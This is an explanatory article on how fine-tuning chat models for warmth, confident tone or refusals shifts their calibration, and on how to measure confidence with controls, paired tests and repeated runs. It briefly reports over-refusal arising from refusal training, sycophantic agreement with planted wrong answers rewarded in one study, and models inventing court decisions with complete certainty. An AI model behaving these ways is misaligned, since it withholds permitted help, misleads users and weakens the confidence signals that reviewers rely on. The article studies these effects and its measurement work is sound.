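# How fine-tuning chat models for tone, persona or refusals affects their calibration

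## What calibration is and what narrow fine-tuning can change

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and its rate of correct answers. A calibrated language model is right on 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence. The same idea applies to any forecaster. If it rains on eight in ten of the days when a weather forecaster announces an 80% chance of rain, the forecaster is calibrated at that level. When some local television stations announced a 100% chance of rain, it rained only seven times in ten, so they were overconfident. A forecaster who announced 50% for those same days would be underconfident.

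Developers often train a finished chat model a little further so that it sounds more confident, treats users more warmly or refuses certain requests. Such narrow fine-tuning uses a small dataset or a reward aimed at one behaviour. It can change the model's confidence while leaving its knowledge roughly the same. Few experiments have measured this change directly, so anyone planning such a fine-tune has to rely partly on studies of broader kinds of training.

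### What "confidence" refers to

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose a multiple-choice question has four options and the model's logits for the letters A, B, C and D are 4, 2, 1 and 1. A softmax over these four letters alone gives probabilities of 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04. The model picks A, and its answer probability, the confidence read from the answer's tokens, is 0.81. For a longer answer, one can multiply the probabilities of successive tokens, but the result then depends on wording as well as content. For example, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" give the same answer but have different probabilities.

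One can also ask the model how sure it is. The reply, perhaps "80%" or "fairly sure", is its stated confidence. This is generated text, and nothing forces it to match the logits. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. They count hedging and refusing to answer as a further signal, since users read both as signs of doubt. A fine-tune that changes how a model talks might therefore shift its stated confidence a lot and its answer probability hardly at all, so any claim that a fine-tune "hurt calibration" has to specify which kind of confidence changed.

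### Calibration and discrimination

A model that gives every answer 72% confidence and is right 72% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify mistakes. Discrimination is the degree to which confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, and this model has none. A model can also discriminate perfectly and be badly calibrated. For example, a model that gives 99% confidence to every right answer and 90% to every wrong one is badly overconfident if half its answers are wrong.

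Real models fall between these extremes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a study of people working alongside AI, found datasets on which the model's confidence was much the same whether its answer was right or wrong. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated the effect of weak discrimination. Their simulated model was well calibrated, had a 25% error rate and discriminated at a level near the lower end of the range that studies report for current methods on factual questions. Despite its good calibration, reducing its errors to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers also meant withholding 52% of its correct answers. With discrimination at the upper end of that range, the loss would still be about 28%.

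### From base model to chat model

Training begins with a very large body of text. The model predicts each next token, and training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

Base models tend to be fairly well calibrated on questions with short answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Suppose that on some set of questions a model puts 70% on its favoured answer and is right 60% of the time. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct text. If answers are simply right or wrong, the average loss is 0.696 at 70% confidence and 0.673 at 60%. Lowering the confidence would therefore reduce the loss,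 and pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues prove one step of this argument and only weaker versions of the others, but their experiments on models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters fit it. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated, and chat models were not.

A chat model is a base model after further training to follow instructions and converse. Developers have several tools for that further training, and they use the same ones for narrow fine-tunes:

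- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example replies, token by token.
- Preference training starts from comparisons: people, or another model, choose the better of two replies, and training makes replies of the preferred kind more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the pairs themselves.
- Reinforcement learning lets the model generate replies, scores them with a reward and raises the probability of those that score well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the reward comes from a second model that has learned to predict people's preferences.

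LoRA (low-rank adaptation) can carry out any of these with fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-8 correction has about 65,000 numbers to learn instead of 16.8 million.

Chat models are usually overconfident after this process. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models with their chat versions on multiple-choice questions. The chat version had both higher accuracy and higher calibration error in every pair. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, also found a significant loss of calibration after instruction tuning in a range of open models.

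The way developers score their models may be part of the cause. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that optimising for such scores teaches models to guess confidently.

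A narrow fine-tune therefore has to be judged against the original chat model, not against perfect calibration. If the fine-tuned model's mean confidence exceeds its accuracy by 15 points, but the gap was already 13 points before the fine-tune, the fine-tune added two. The original model's gap usually can't be looked up. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports or model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results in each but no calibration figures. They offer the review as an illustration, not a full survey, but it suggests that whoever runs the fine-tune will have to measure the original model's calibration too.

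### Three kinds of narrow fine-tune

Developers often build the data for a change of tone by rewriting ordinary replies. To make a model sound confident, they might take a question about the capital of Australia and change the reply from "I believe it's Canberra, though you may want to check" to "It's Canberra, without question." A few thousand questions paired with rewritten replies make a dataset for SFT. Reinforcement learning can also encourage a confident tone by rewarding words that sound certain. Sahoo (2026) included such a reward, worth up to half a point per reply, in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*.

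To give chat models an agreeable persona, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o make the replies in real conversations warmer, then fine-tuned five models on the result. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), prints the instructions: keep every factual detail, validate the user's feelings, write as if to a trusted friend, and say "we". Under such instructions, "Put it in water; a fresh egg sinks" might become "I'm glad you're checking first! Let's pop it in some water, and if it sinks, we're fine." Sahoo's experiment instead planted a wrong answer in the prompts and gave the model a reward of one point for agreeing with it, minus one for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging.

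Refusal training uses examples in which a request the developer wants the model to decline is followed by a short apology. For example, a request for help breaking into a neighbour's flat gets the reply "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." A careful dataset also includes harmless requests that look similar, such as a question about how locks work, with helpful answers. Without these, the model may learn to refuse harmless requests too, which is known as over-refusal. Refusals tend to open with the same few phrases ("I'm sorry", "I can't", "Unfortunately"), which matters for measurement.

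### Why confidence can move when accuracy does not

Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the highest probability. Suppose fine-tuning multiplies the four logits from earlier (4, 2, 1 and 1) by 1.5, giving 6, 3, 1.5 and 1.5. The model still picks A, but its answer probability rises from 0.81 to 0.93. If the same thing happens across a whole test, accuracy doesn't change, but the model becomes more overconfident, or better calibrated if it was underconfident before.

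Nothing in the three datasets counteracts such a drift. The rewritten reply about Canberra sounds certain, and so does the rewritten version of any mistaken reply. The examples train a manner of answering and contain no signal about whether the model is right. During pretraining, overconfidence on factual questions raised the loss, and training corrected it. A few thousand pairs about tone seldom contain anything that would do the same. This is an inference from how the loss works, and it gives stronger support to the claim that confidence can drift than to any prediction of how far or in which direction.

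Refusal training can also change measured confidence. Suppose it gives the word "I", the usual opening of an apology, a logit of 3 on the same multiple-choice question. The logits for A to D stay the same, but the probability of A falls from 0.81 to 0.62 because "I" now has part of the total probability. This change disappears if an evaluator rescales the probabilities of the four letters to add up to one.

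Measurements of ordinary SFT confirm that its effect on confidence is hard to predict. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compares twelve ways of scoring confidence before and after fine-tuning, across six models and three tasks (translation, question answering and mathematics). The scores became worse guides to answer quality in 112 of the 216 combinations and better ones in 104. In one example, the model correctly answered that lightning can strike the same place twice, with a confidence of 0.39; after fine-tuning, it gave the wrong answer with a confidence of 0.70. The study's main measure is whether confidence ranks good outputs above poor ones, so its counts describe discrimination more than calibration in the strict sense. The models were also trained for a task, on data that included correct answers, rather than for a manner of responding.

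Fine-tuning can also change accuracy. The warm models of Ibrahim and colleagues, apart from the smallest, scored about as well as the originals on a standard multiple-choice knowledge test, but the warm models' error rate on open-ended questions rose by about seven percentage points on average. If a model makes more mistakes while its confidence stays the same, it has become more overconfident. Comparing a model's calibration before and after fine-tuning therefore requires measuring both accuracy and confidence on the same questions.

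### Who relies on a model's confidence

Users see only the text, so they first judge a model's confidence by its wording. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that people tend to act on an answer that sounds sure and check one that sounds hesitant. Their paper cites evaluations in which leading language models, when given legal work, invented court decisions and presented them with complete certainty. Fine-tuning for tone changes the wording users rely on by design.

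Software also relies on a model's confidence. In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and the system passes the question to a stronger model if confidence is low. Li (2025), in *ConfTuner*, found that cascades worked better when stated confidence was better calibrated. Other systems use confidence to decide when to search for documents or how much computation to use. It matters when the model gives its confidence. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on mathematics problems was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones when the model gave it before solving the problem. When the model gave it afterwards, a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one about 79% of the time.

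Human review queues are perhaps the most exposed to changes in calibration. A bank might send every answer below 80% confidence to a member of staff. If a fine-tune for tone raises the model's confidence by ten percentage points without changing its accuracy, answers that used to score between 70% and 80% will go straight to customers. If a quarter of those answers are wrong, customers will receive the errors, but the bank's accuracy report won't change. The bank can get the old queue back by moving its threshold to 90% if the fine-tune raised all the scores equally, but no threshold will restore it if the fine-tune also weakened discrimination.

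## Setting up the comparison: the original model, a neutral control and repeated runs

If the bank's fine-tuned model is more overconfident than the original, the new tone is only one possible cause, because fine-tuning on any set of conversations can change a model's confidence. To separate the two causes, the bank can fine-tune another copy of the original on the same conversations without the new tone, and measure all three models on the same questions.

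### The neutral control

The extra copy is a neutral control, fine-tuned on the same data but without the tone, persona or refusals under study. It also uses the same number of training steps, batch size, LoRA rank and learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. In one comparison in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), changing the learning-rate schedule cut the damage to stated confidence by more than a third.

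For a tone or a persona, the control's data usually exist already, because a developer who rewrote replies to make them warmer still has the originals. But the two sets of replies can differ in other ways too. If a model such as GPT-4o did the rewriting, the new replies also carry its vocabulary and habits, so a stricter control uses replies that the same model has paraphrased without changing their tone. Warm replies may also be longer, as in the egg example, so the same number of examples contains more tokens to learn from.

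Refusals are harder to match, because the control shouldn't be trained to comply with harmful requests. One option is to replace the refused requests with harmless ones that look similar, such as the question about locks, and give them ordinary answers. The control then differs in its prompts as well as its replies. Another option is to keep the prompts and use the original model's own replies. Those replies are already probable under the original weights, so training on them will probably change the model less than training on text from another source would. The control may therefore understate the general effect of fine-tuning. With reinforcement learning, the control needs the same prompts and number of updates, with a reward that doesn't depend on the behaviour under study. Sahoo did train a neutral model, but it differed from the agreeable one in both data and training method.

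Suppose the confidence gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) is 13 points in the original model and 19 points in a warm fine-tune. With only these two models, we would probably conclude that warmth added six points. The table shows how that conclusion would change with three possible results for the control. All the figures are invented.

| Confidence gap of the neutral control | Effect of fine-tuning on these conversations | Effect of the warm tone |
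|---|---|---|
| No control trained | Unknown | Apparently +6 |
| 13 points | 0 | +6 |
| 18 points | +5 | +1 |
| 22 points | +9 | −3 |

Most of the change may come from fine-tuning itself. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) report that a control without the warm tone lost about as much performance as the warm model, or more.

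The effect of the tone is the warm model's gap minus the control's, so that calculation doesn't use the original model's gap. The bank still needs the original figure, because its customers will experience the full six-point rise whatever caused it. The control helps the bank decide what to change. If the control's gap is 18 points, a milder tone would reduce the warm model's gap by only one point, and the bank would do better to look at its data or its learning rate.

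### How far ordinary fine-tuning moves confidence

*Confident in a Confidence Score* gives some idea of how much a neutral control's results might change. Its experiments used two small, fairly old models (BART and Flan-T5), Llama 3.1 8B, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Qwen 2.5 14B. The tasks included translating English into Afrikaans and answering questions about a passage, and each model trained on 7,000 to 10,000 examples per task. Results got worse for 112 combinations of model, task and confidence score and improved for 104. Over three training runs, the change was statistically significant for 43 of the combinations that got worse and 47 of those that improved.

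The measure behind these counts is the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). To compute it, one removes the model's answers one at a time, starting with the least confident, and tracks the average quality of those that remain. If confidence is informative, the average rises. PRR compares the area under this curve, A_conf, with the area for random removal and the area for an ideal order that removes the worst answers first:

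PRR = (A_conf − A_random) / (A_ideal − A_random)

A PRR of 1 matches the ideal order, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse. For example, if four answers ranked from least to most confident are wrong, right, wrong and right, the share of right answers is 1/2 with all four, 2/3 after one removal, 1/2 after two and 1 after three, which averages 0.67. The ideal order gives 1/2, 2/3, 1 and 1, an average of 0.79, and random removal averages 0.5. The PRR is the ranking's gain over random removal divided by the ideal order's gain, or about 0.57.

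The PRR depends only on how the confidence scores order the answers. If half the answers are right, confidences of 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% are 15 points too high on average, and confidences of 96%, 97%, 98% and 99% are 47.5 points too high, yet the PRR is 0.57 for both sets. The PRR measures discrimination, so it would not change if fine-tuning for tone raised every confidence score without reordering the answers.

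The near-even split between worse and better also has a technical cause. Some of the twelve scores rise with confidence, such as the average log probability of the output's tokens. Others fall, such as entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. The paper's appendix gives this as the reason paired scores have mirrored results. For BART on translation, PRR rose by 0.209 with token probability as the score and fell by 0.208 with entropy, so essentially one change is counted as both an improvement and a deterioration. With this mix of scores, a near-even split would be likely whatever fine-tuning did. The counts are therefore poor evidence of how often confidence gets worse, though they are good evidence that it changes.

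A single score avoids the double counting. In a further test, the researchers fine-tuned the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and measured how often a right answer had a higher average token probability than a wrong one. Chance would give 50%. The figure fell from 69% to 55% for Qwen and from 53% to 47% for Llama, and rose by 6 to 12 points for the other four models.

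Discrimination also changed sharply during training, with PRR falling by as much as 0.29 from one epoch (a pass through the training data) to the next. Between the first epoch and the end of training, Llama's token probabilities rose while its answers got worse on 51% of the test questions about passages. On translation, Flan-T5's confidence fell while its quality improved for 80% of the items.

Before fine-tuning, some of the models' outputs were hardly attempts at the task, so part of the change after fine-tuning reflects the models learning what to do. PRR was lower at the end of training than at the end of the first epoch in 110 combinations, but only two of those drops were significant. A chat model that already answers questions and only learns a new tone may change less, but we can't tell from these experiments.

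Fine-tuning for a task can also greatly improve calibration. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) trained two Ministral 3 chat models to predict whether a reader of a Luxembourgish news site would like or dislike a comment, given that reader's earlier reactions. To measure expected calibration error (ECE), they grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. In the 8-billion-parameter model, ECE fell from 0.200 to 0.006 while accuracy rose from 54% to 76%. In the 3-billion-parameter model, ECE fell from 0.165 to 0.009.

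Both original models were less accurate and less well calibrated than a simple baseline, the share of likes in each reader's past reactions. The training data probably explain most of the gain from fine-tuning. They included 57,185 cases that recorded how readers reacted, so the loss penalized overconfidence on the same kind of prediction that the test required. Conversations rewritten for tone contain no such record of outcomes. A control trained on questions with correct answers might likewise become better calibrated than the original, and a warm model trained on chat would then look worse than the control for reasons unrelated to warmth.

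### Test questions, prompts and checkpoints

The test questions should come mainly from outside the training domain. Schwager and colleagues tested on 783 readers who were absent from the training data, but all of them used the same news site, so performance on other kinds of data remains an open question. Similarity to the training data can also raise confidence by itself. In *Confident in a Confidence Score*, outputs for questions that resembled the training data had slightly higher token probabilities on some tasks, which is little evidence that those outputs were right.

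For a persona trained on everyday conversations, general-knowledge and examination questions fall outside the training domain. A smaller set of questions from the intended use is worth adding, because people will rely on the model's confidence there. For the bank, this set would contain real customer questions with checked answers. Any question that also appears in the training data has to be removed.

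All the models need the same system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), question wording and order of answer options. They also need the same chat template, the layout of markers that separates the user's turns from the model's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that chat models are up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers that appear as the user's text. If an evaluator tests the original with one template and the fine-tune with another, the change of template could produce a larger shift than the fine-tuning. If the warm model will run with its own system prompt, the evaluator can test every model both with and without it.

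A comparison at the end of training shows the effect of only one amount of training. Developers can save checkpoints (copies of the weights) at perhaps 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the steps to see whether the difference between the warm model and its control grows as the model becomes warmer. A difference that grows with training is better evidence that the tone is responsible than a difference at one checkpoint, given how far PRR could move in one epoch. The checkpoints also let developers look for the least training that produces the desired tone.

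The control should match the warm model in both the number of training examples and the number of steps. In *Confident in a Confidence Score*, models trained on 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 examples for the same number of epochs differed significantly in PRR in 31 of the 216 combinations. Because more examples meant more steps, the researchers then fixed the steps at 2,500. Significant differences remained in 13 combinations. Early stopping, which ends training when a validation score stops improving, may halt the control and the warm model at different points. It is safer to fix the number of steps beforehand and choose the final checkpoint using questions outside the test set.

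### How many questions the test needs

A test on a limited number of questions gives only an estimate of a model's calibration. Sahoo measured ECE on 1,000 multiple-choice questions and found 0.097 for the original model (95% confidence interval 0.075 to 0.126) and 0.103 for the agreeable model (0.082 to 0.135). The difference between the models is 0.006, while each interval is about 0.05 wide, so the data are compatible with a small worsening, no change or a small improvement.

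Sahoo computed these intervals with the bootstrap, which draws 1,000 questions at random from the 1,000 in the test, allowing repeats, and recalculates ECE. The middle 95% of the results from 2,000 such draws form the interval. Formulas for such an interval also exist, but they depend on how many groups the evaluator uses. For the squared version of ECE, *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) gives the typical condition that the number of groups must be much larger than the fourth root of the number of questions and much smaller than the number of questions. The fourth root of 1,000 is about 6, and Sahoo's 11 groups are not much larger than that.

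More questions narrow the interval, but slowly. Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the standard error of an average score shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the interval takes four times as many. ECE is not a simple average, but the rule is a reasonable guide. An interval of 0.05 at 1,000 questions would shrink to about 0.025 at 4,000, and reaching 0.006 would take roughly 70,000.

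Fortunately, the evaluator cares about the difference between two models, and testing both on the same questions measures that difference more precisely than the separate intervals suggest. A question that is hard for the control is usually hard for the warm model too, and this shared difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. For scores A and B on the same questions:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

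If the two models answer the same questions and their scores vary equally with a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference between their scores is half what it would be with separate sets of questions, so half as many questions give the same precision. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that this variance can fall to zero when the scores are perfectly correlated. In 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that the unpaired calculation needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. Those comparisons were between different models. A warm model and its control start from the same weights, so they will probably agree more often and gain more from pairing.

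Kotawala also gives a formula for the smallest change that a test can reliably detect. At the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detection, it is 2.80 × σ / √N, where N is the number of questions and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the models on each question. Suppose both models are right on about 55% of 1,000 questions, and fine-tuning has changed whether the answer is right on 10% of them. Then σ is about 0.32, and the smallest detectable change in accuracy is about 2.8 percentage points. With a separate set of 1,000 questions for each model, it would be 6.2 points.

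The same calculation works for the confidence gap, because each question has its own value, which is the confidence minus 1 if the answer is right and the confidence itself if it is wrong. ECE is defined only for a set of answers, so the evaluator can compare it between models with a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample of questions, computes both models' ECEs on that sample and records the difference.

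These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Answers to several questions about one passage, or to translations of one question, tend to be right or wrong together, so they provide less information than the same number of independent answers. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test. A bootstrap can account for them by resampling whole groups instead of single questions.

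### Repeated training runs

Training also involves chance, which neither pairing nor a longer test accounts for. The random seed, a number that starts the computer's random choices, determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of a LoRA correction. A different seed gives a slightly different model, which may be calibrated differently.

Results can vary between runs by as much as the effect. For Gemma 2 2B on translation, *Confident in a Confidence Score* reports an average PRR gain of 0.117 for token probability over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.121. For Llama, the gain was 0.092 and the standard deviation 0.107. A single run could easily have shown no gain, or twice the average. Sahoo lists repeating the experiment with several seeds among the steps still needed for the agreeable model.

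The control and the behaviour fine-tune should use the same set of seeds, so that both models in each pair are trained on the examples in the same order. The evaluator then calculates the difference within each pair. If the warm model's confidence gap exceeds the control's by 1, 2 and 3 points over three seeds, the average difference is 2 points, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 4.5 and so includes zero. Five seeds with the same average and spread would give an interval from about 0.8 to 3.2. That takes ten training runs, five for the warm model and five for the control. With four checkpoints from each run, the evaluator has 40 models to test besides the original.

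## Reading confidence from token probabilities and from the model's own statements

The evaluator needs a confidence between 0 and 1 for every answer from each of these models. It can come from the logits, the model's own words or repeated answers to the same question. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on ordinary chat models, so most of what follows about changes in tone is inferred from how each method works.

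### The probabilities of the answer letters

The cheapest method needs a multiple-choice question and access to the logits:

```
Reply with the letter of one option and nothing else.
What is the capital of Australia?
A. Canberra
B. Sydney
C. Melbourne
D. Perth
```

The evaluator starts the model's reply with "Answer:" and reads the next-token logits of the four letters. If they are 4, 2, 1 and 1, as in the earlier example, a softmax over the letters gives A a confidence of 0.81.

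Many evaluations leave out "Answer:" and read the first token of the reply, which works only if the model opens with a letter. Suppose fine-tuning for warmth has taught the model to open with "Great question!", and "Great" now has a logit of 7. The four letters then share about 6% of the probability, and A has less than 5%. As with refusals, a softmax over the letters alone hides the change, because it still gives A 0.81 even though the model would rarely open with it.

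*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the letter with the highest first-token probability differed from the option in the written reply. The study tested three Llama 2 chat models and three Mistral models on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test covering 57 subjects. Although the prompt asked for a single letter, the two answers differed on 51.4% of the questions for Llama 2 7B and on 9% to 15% for the Mistral models. Llama 2 7B scored 41.0% when graded on its written replies and 34.9% when graded on its first tokens. On questions about public issues, which it often refused, the mismatch reached 66.2%. Newer models may follow format instructions more closely, but the mismatch was worst in models with heavy conversational or safety training, and many narrow fine-tunes add more of that training.

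Adding an example to the prompt to enforce the answer format can create a new bias. When Wang and colleagues used an example that ended in "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% with a plain instruction. *Look at the Text* (2024) also reports that chat models' written answers were more stable than their first-token choices when the researchers altered the prompts.

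If the evaluator starts the reply with "Answer:", a greeting can no longer come before the letter, which removes much of the problem. The evaluator can instead let the model write freely, find the letter in its reply and read the four probabilities at that position. But if the reply is "Great question! It's Canberra, so the answer is A", the model has named the city before giving the letter, so the probability of A will be close to 1 however unsure the model was at the start.

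Either way, it is worth recording the total probability of the four letters and how often the top letter matches the written reply. If the four letters total 95% in the neutral control but 40% in the warm model, the letter probabilities are a much poorer guide to what the warm model would write.

### The probability of a free-text answer

The bank's customers ask questions that don't come with four answer options, so the model answers in free text. To score its confidence in such an answer, evaluators often take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which, unlike the product, doesn't shrink merely because an answer is long. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.71.

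The probability a model assigns to an answer depends heavily on the text that comes before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, collected short answers from five chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets, then computed the probability of those same answers after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers, which asked for a short guess and a probability. The answers looked underconfident after the bare question in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and overconfident after the original prompt in all 20.

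The prompt also changed how well token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones. A right answer had a higher probability than a wrong one 57% of the time after the bare question and 76% of the time after the original prompt. The same figure for the models' stated confidence in these answers was 70%, so an evaluator could find either method better at separating them, depending on the prompt. Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short answer.

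For a fine-tuned model, the evaluator should therefore score the model's own answer under the prompt that produced it, rather than reuse the original model's answers so that every model scores the same text. Kim and Kang found that, under the prompt asking for a guess and a probability, a model's answers to that prompt scored 0.187 higher than its answers to a different one. A warm model would probably give the original's plainer wording a low probability for a similar reason, whether or not it could answer the question correctly.

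The difference in ECE between answer probability and stated confidence was steadier when models answered with multiple-choice letters. The same change of prompt moved it by 0.057 or less in four of the five models, though by as much as 0.343 in Qwen3.5-9B. This is a good reason to keep a multiple-choice set in the test even when the product will only answer in free text.

### The probability of "true"

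An evaluator can also show the model an answer and ask for a verdict:

```
Question: What is the capital of Australia?
Proposed answer: Canberra
Is the proposed answer true or false? Reply with one word.
```

The confidence, which researchers call P(True), is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". Logits of 3 for "True" and 1 for "False" give a confidence of 0.88. P(True) works for answers of any length because the model's verdict is always one word.

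*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Anthropic, 2022) reports that P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, was well calibrated when the prompt included a few solved examples and less so without them. The models tended to overestimate how plausible their own answers were, but judged them better when first shown many of their own attempts at the question.

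A model trained to be agreeable might say "True" more readily to any proposed answer. P(True) would then rise for right answers even if the model were no more confident in them. To detect this, the evaluator can also propose wrong answers. If P(True) rises as much for Sydney as for Canberra when each is proposed as the capital of Australia, the model has become more agreeable in general.

Even ordinary chat models only weakly distinguish correct proposed answers from wrong ones. When Kim and Kang supplied an answer and asked for a probability, the models gave the correct answer only 5.6 points more on average than a plausible wrong one. They gave both answers the same confidence in 46% of the pairs and gave the wrong answer more in 22%. Confidence also depended on wording, as two correct names for the same thing could differ by 11 points on average.

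### A stated percentage

Many commercial services don't give access to logits, and then the evaluator has to ask:

```
How likely is it that your answer is correct?
Reply with a whole number from 0 to 100 and nothing else.
```

The request for a confidence score can go in the same prompt as the question or in a separate one after the model has answered. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) used a separate request that explained what scores of 0, 70 and 100 meant. A program extracted the last number after the word "Confidence". A separate request is probably safer after fine-tuning for tone, because the model can first write its answer in its usual manner.

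Some models ignore the format anyway. When Kim and Kang asked for a whole number from 0 to 100, Llama 3 8B often left out the label that their program looked for, so they could keep only 26% of its replies, compared with at least 99% for each of the other models. A warm model might reply "I'm really sure about this one!", which contains no number. Dropping such replies can distort the result, because they may not be a random sample. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026), the program failed to extract a confidence from 18.8% of the right answers and 10.1% of the wrong ones. Evaluators should report the failure rate for every model and compare confidence only on the questions where all of them gave a usable number.

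Stated confidences cluster near the top of the scale. Cacioli gave 524 trivia questions to seven chat models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and asked for a percentage after each answer. On average, 91.7% of the stated confidences were 95% or higher, although most of the models answered between 59% and 76% of the questions correctly. Two models never stated a confidence below 50%.

Larger models also give the same few confidence values most of the time. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common values accounted for 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated exactly 100 for 68.4% of the questions and answered 79% of those correctly. GPT-5.2 most often stated 95, and it answered 85% of those questions correctly.

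Such clustering makes the effect of a confident tone hard to measure. If the original model's stated confidence is already 95% on almost every answer, fine-tuning it to sound more certain can add at most five points, and the evaluator might conclude that the new tone is harmless. A threshold of 80% would also send almost nothing to the bank's staff, before or after the fine-tune.

Dai and Wang found that all their models separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better when they rated their confidence from 0 to 20 rather than 0 to 100. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 didn't spread the ratings out, because the models kept choosing numbers near the top.

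Where logits are available, the evaluator can look behind the written number. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that starts the confidence with "0." and reads the probabilities P(d) of the ten digits that could come next:

c = Σ_d P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

The added 0.05 puts each digit at the middle of its range, so 9 counts as 0.95. If the digit 9 has a probability of 0.6, 8 has 0.3 and 5 has 0.1, then c is 0.88. The model would write "0.9", and it would still write "0.9" if fine-tuning raised the probability of 9 to 0.95. But c would rise to 0.945 if the remaining probability went to 8. c still measures stated confidence, because it uses the probabilities of the confidence digits and not those of the answer.

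### A verbal scale

Some evaluators ask models to state their confidence in words, because people rarely talk in percentages. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high" and mapped the steps to 0, 0.17, 0.33, 0.5, 0.67, 0.83 and 1. The model's training doesn't guarantee that "high" means 83%, so part of any calibration error measured this way comes from the evaluator's choice of numbers. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reduces the ambiguity by printing a range beside each phrase in the prompt, such as 0.5 to 0.6 for "better than even".

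Phrases also differ in how probable they are before the model has seen any question. Shorter labels tend to have an advantage, so Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues subtracted each label's log probability in a prompt without the question from its log probability in the real prompt. A fine-tune for tone could change these starting probabilities directly. A model that has learned to write "without question" and "absolutely" will probably favour "very high" for any answer. If so, its log probability for that label should also rise in the prompt without a question, which an evaluator can check.

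A badly placed confidence scale can stop a model from answering the question. In a second condition, Cacioli replaced the request for a percentage with a ten-step verbal scale, and accuracy fell below 5% in five of the seven models. This may be because the instruction referred to "the answer above" before the model had given one. The other two models scored 65% and 25%, but most of their replies were unusable. An evaluator who looks only at confidence could miss such a failure, so the results should include accuracy under each confidence prompt.

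### Agreement across repeated samples

The last method is to ask the same question several times, with random sampling switched on, and count how often the most common answer appears. If eight of ten replies give Canberra, the confidence is 80%. The method requires neither logits nor a statement of confidence. Replies such as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra, of course" have to count as the same answer, and for longer replies a person or another model has to decide which ones agree.

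Agreement across ten samples gives only a rough figure. If the true rate is 80%, the standard error is about 13 points for a single question, although these errors partly cancel over a large test. For a one-letter answer sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, agreement is a noisy estimate of the letter's probability, and reading the logits takes less compute. Sampling is more useful for free-text answers, because it counts different wordings of the same answer together.

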